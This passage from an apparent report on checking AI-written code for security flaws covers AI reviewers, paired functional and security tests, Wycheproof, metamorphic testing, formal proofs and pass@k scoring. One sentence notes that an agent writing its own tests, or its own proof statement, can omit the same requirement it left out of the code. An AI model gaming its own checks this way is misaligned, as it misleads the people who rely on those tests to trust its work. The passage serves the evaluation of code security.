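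A reviewer can also work alongside the model that writes the code. Al Mamun and Uddin compared SecGent with a pair of agents, one of which wrote a program while the other approved it or asked for changes. Across four open-weight models, adding the reviewer raised the share of programs that passed CWEval's security tests from 54% to 62%. Giving the writer relevant CWE descriptions and a general request for secure code, with no reviewer, raised it to 70%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two methods reached 88.6% and 89.1%, compared with 81.2% for a plain request. The reviewer was told to judge the program against the task, which didn't mention security, so a reviewer told to look for attacks might have done better.

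### Shared blind spots

A second model adds less if it tends to miss the same things as the first. In LSCBench, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, or 44%. Given the models' individual scores, this share would have been about 76% if their successes had been unrelated, so they clearly tended to fail on the same tasks.

Wu and colleagues see an argument for using several models, since the best one alone succeeded on only 113 tasks. This helps developers only if they can tell which model's program is secure. The figures also measure how well models write code, and a model may detect in review a flaw that it introduced, as the agents in the ETH Zurich study did about 70% of the time. But a reviewing model that has not been told a setting is secret has no more basis than the writing model for flagging code that prints it. In such cases, telling the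 reviewer how people will use the program probably matters more than choosing a different model.

### Security tests that come in pairs

Tests that attack a program can detect missing security properties without anyone having to judge whether a suspicious line is harmful. CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, runs functional and security tests on the same program for each of its 119 tasks, which cover 31 CWE types. In one task, the model writes a function that adds a user's message to a log. The functional test logs an ordinary message such as "Hello, World!", and the security test logs a message with a line break to check whether a user could insert a false record by making one entry look like two. When four open-weight models wrote programs in response to a plain request, 29.2% of the working programs failed a security test.

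A security test can itself be faulty. Many of the public tests that Wu and colleagues started from searched the source code for certain text and never attacked the program. Some would even pass a vulnerable program if someone added the right comment. Security experts therefore rewrote the tests so that each one attacks the running program, and checked them against four versions of the code:

| Version | Functional tests | Security tests |
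|---|---|---|
| Original program with the flaw | Must pass | Must fail |
| Repaired program | Must pass | Must pass |
| Flawed program with the repair pasted in as comments | Not part of this check | Must fail |
| Task with the missing code left unwritten | Must fail | Must fail |

The version with comments contains all the text of the repair but behaves exactly like the flawed program, so a test that passes it must be checking the text rather than the program's behavior. Running the test on the repaired program catches the opposite error, a test so strict that even sound code fails.

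These checks show that a test can detect its target flaw, but they can't show that the repaired program has no other flaws. A model's program might also avoid the original flaw but add a new one that no test covers, so LSCBench's joint scores are probably somewhat too high as a measure of overall security.

### Inputs that a library must reject

Project Wycheproof saves testers of cryptographic libraries from having to invent attacks. A typical entry for a signature scheme contains a public key, a message, a signature and the verdict that a correct library should return. Many signatures, such as the two zeros that Java accepted, are malformed in ways known to cause trouble. The tester runs the library on every entry and compares its verdicts with the expected ones, without needing to know why a signature is dangerous. Some unusual entries are valid, so a library that rejects everything unusual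 will fail.

Wycheproof is most useful when a model has written a cryptographic algorithm itself or changed an existing library. It is less useful for the much more common program that only calls a library, because it doesn't check where that program gets its key.

### Comparing one run with another

Ordinary tests need a known correct answer, which randomized encryption doesn't have. In *metamorphic testing*, the tester instead changes something about the input between runs and checks whether the output correctly changes or stays the same.

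The earlier checks for fixed nonces and salts are of this kind, and tools such as dudect apply the same idea to running times.

The method also works for some access rules. A tester can log in as two unrelated customers and request the same invoice from both accounts. The program shouldn't show it to both. A script could repeat this check for thousands of URLs on a website without anyone specifying what each page should contain.

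But someone has to choose a relation that fits the data. The invoice check would raise a false alarm if applied to a public price list or to an invoice that two colleagues share. A relation also covers only the runs that the tester compares, so a test that encrypts a message twice in a row misses a nonce that repeats later.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes the required property as a precise mathematical statement about the program, and software called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows. This used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

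Language models have made formal verification much less work. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first found and fixed bugs that made the property false.

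One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could not establish this, since even 32 bytes of input have 2²⁵⁶ possible values. But the proof doesn't cover longer inputs or multithreaded programs. Because it only concerns memory errors, it also doesn't show whether a program checks signatures or keeps its keys secret.

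A true statement can also be too weak to establish security. The round-trip equation for encryption, for example, holds even with a fixed nonce. If one model writes both the program and the statement, it can omit the same requirement from both, just as an agent can when it writes its own tests. The checker verifies the proof but not whether the statement covers every requirement, so anyone relying on the proof has to read the statement.

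### One secure program in five

Even with a perfect detector, the choice of score can change how safe a model seems. Suppose that 60% of a model's programs for a task are secure and that each attempt is independent of the others. For five attempts:

chance that at least one is secure = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

chance that all five are secure = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

A benchmark that requires only one secure program in five attempts would score a model at 99% even if each program had a 40% chance of being insecure. A user who takes a single program faces that 40% risk, and a company that uses one program in each of five products will very likely have at least one insecure product.

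Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a fixed set of attempts. If a model writes n programs and c of them succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If three of five programs are secure, there are ten possible pairs of programs and only one pair has no secure program in it, so pass@2 is 90%. Pass@1 is 60%, which is the figure that matters to someone who can't tell the programs apart.

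Real attempts aren't independent in the way the example assumes. In the study by Al Mamun and Uddin, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B wrote working, secure code in 53.6% of single attempts. With the same chance of success on every task, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded 98% of the time. The actual figure was 75.6%, because the model repeatedly failed some tasks. Generating more programs for those tasks is unlikely to help, even with good security tests.

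### Why function and security need a joint score

Separate scores for function and security leave out whether the same programs passed both. If 80% of programs work and 60% are secure, the share that do both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Averages for the four open-weight models in the same study show how much this can matter:

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
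| Plain request | 73.0% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| CodeGuarder, which supplies examples of flawed and repaired code | 60.1% | 59.6% | 51.9% |
| AI reviewer | 79.1% | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| Relevant CWE descriptions | 69.5% | 70.4% | 61.9% |

CodeGuarder improved the security score by more than five points but hardly changed the joint score for security and functionality, because fewer of its programs worked. Security scores alone would therefore have made it look like a clear success.

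Wu and colleagues say they use the joint score because, in the extreme case, a program that does nothing is hard to attack. Their tests should catch an empty submission, since they kept a task only if the unwritten version failed both sets of tests. But a program that leaves out a risky feature could still pass the security tests for it, and only a functional test would detect the omission.

### Matching methods to properties

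For each missing property, the table lists the methods that can detect it and an important case they can miss. For most of these properties, a careful human or AI reviewer can also help by reading the code.

| Property | Methods that can detect its absence | What they can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Altered messages cause an error | Security test that changes an encrypted message; static rule that requires authentication | A static rule may not recognise a separate MAC and so flag sound code |
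| Forged signatures fail | Wycheproof for libraries; security test for the whole program | Malformed signatures that nobody has thought to include |
| The certificate belongs to the right server | Static analysis; connection to a test server with the wrong certificate | A fault that appears only with a kind of certificate the tester didn't try |
| Keys are secret and unpredictable | Static analysis that traces where the key comes from | Constants that reach the key indirectly; statistical tests of the output are no substitute |
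| Nonces never repeat under one key | Static analysis; metamorphic test that encrypts a message twice | Repeats after a restart or after very many messages |
| Passwords have different salts and enough iterations | Static analysis; metamorphic test with two identical passwords, for the salt only | Settings that the program reads from elsewhere when it runs |
| Password guessing has a limit | Security test that sends many wrong passwords and then the right one | Guesses spread over many accounts |
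| Running time doesn't depend on secrets | Timing tools; proof | Small leaks, or physical effects that the proof's rules leave out |
| Memory accesses stay within bounds | Security test; static analysis; proof | Inputs or conditions outside the test or the proved statement |
| Users see only what the owner permits | Security or metamorphic test with several accounts; proof, once someone has stated the rule | Any rule that nobody has stated |
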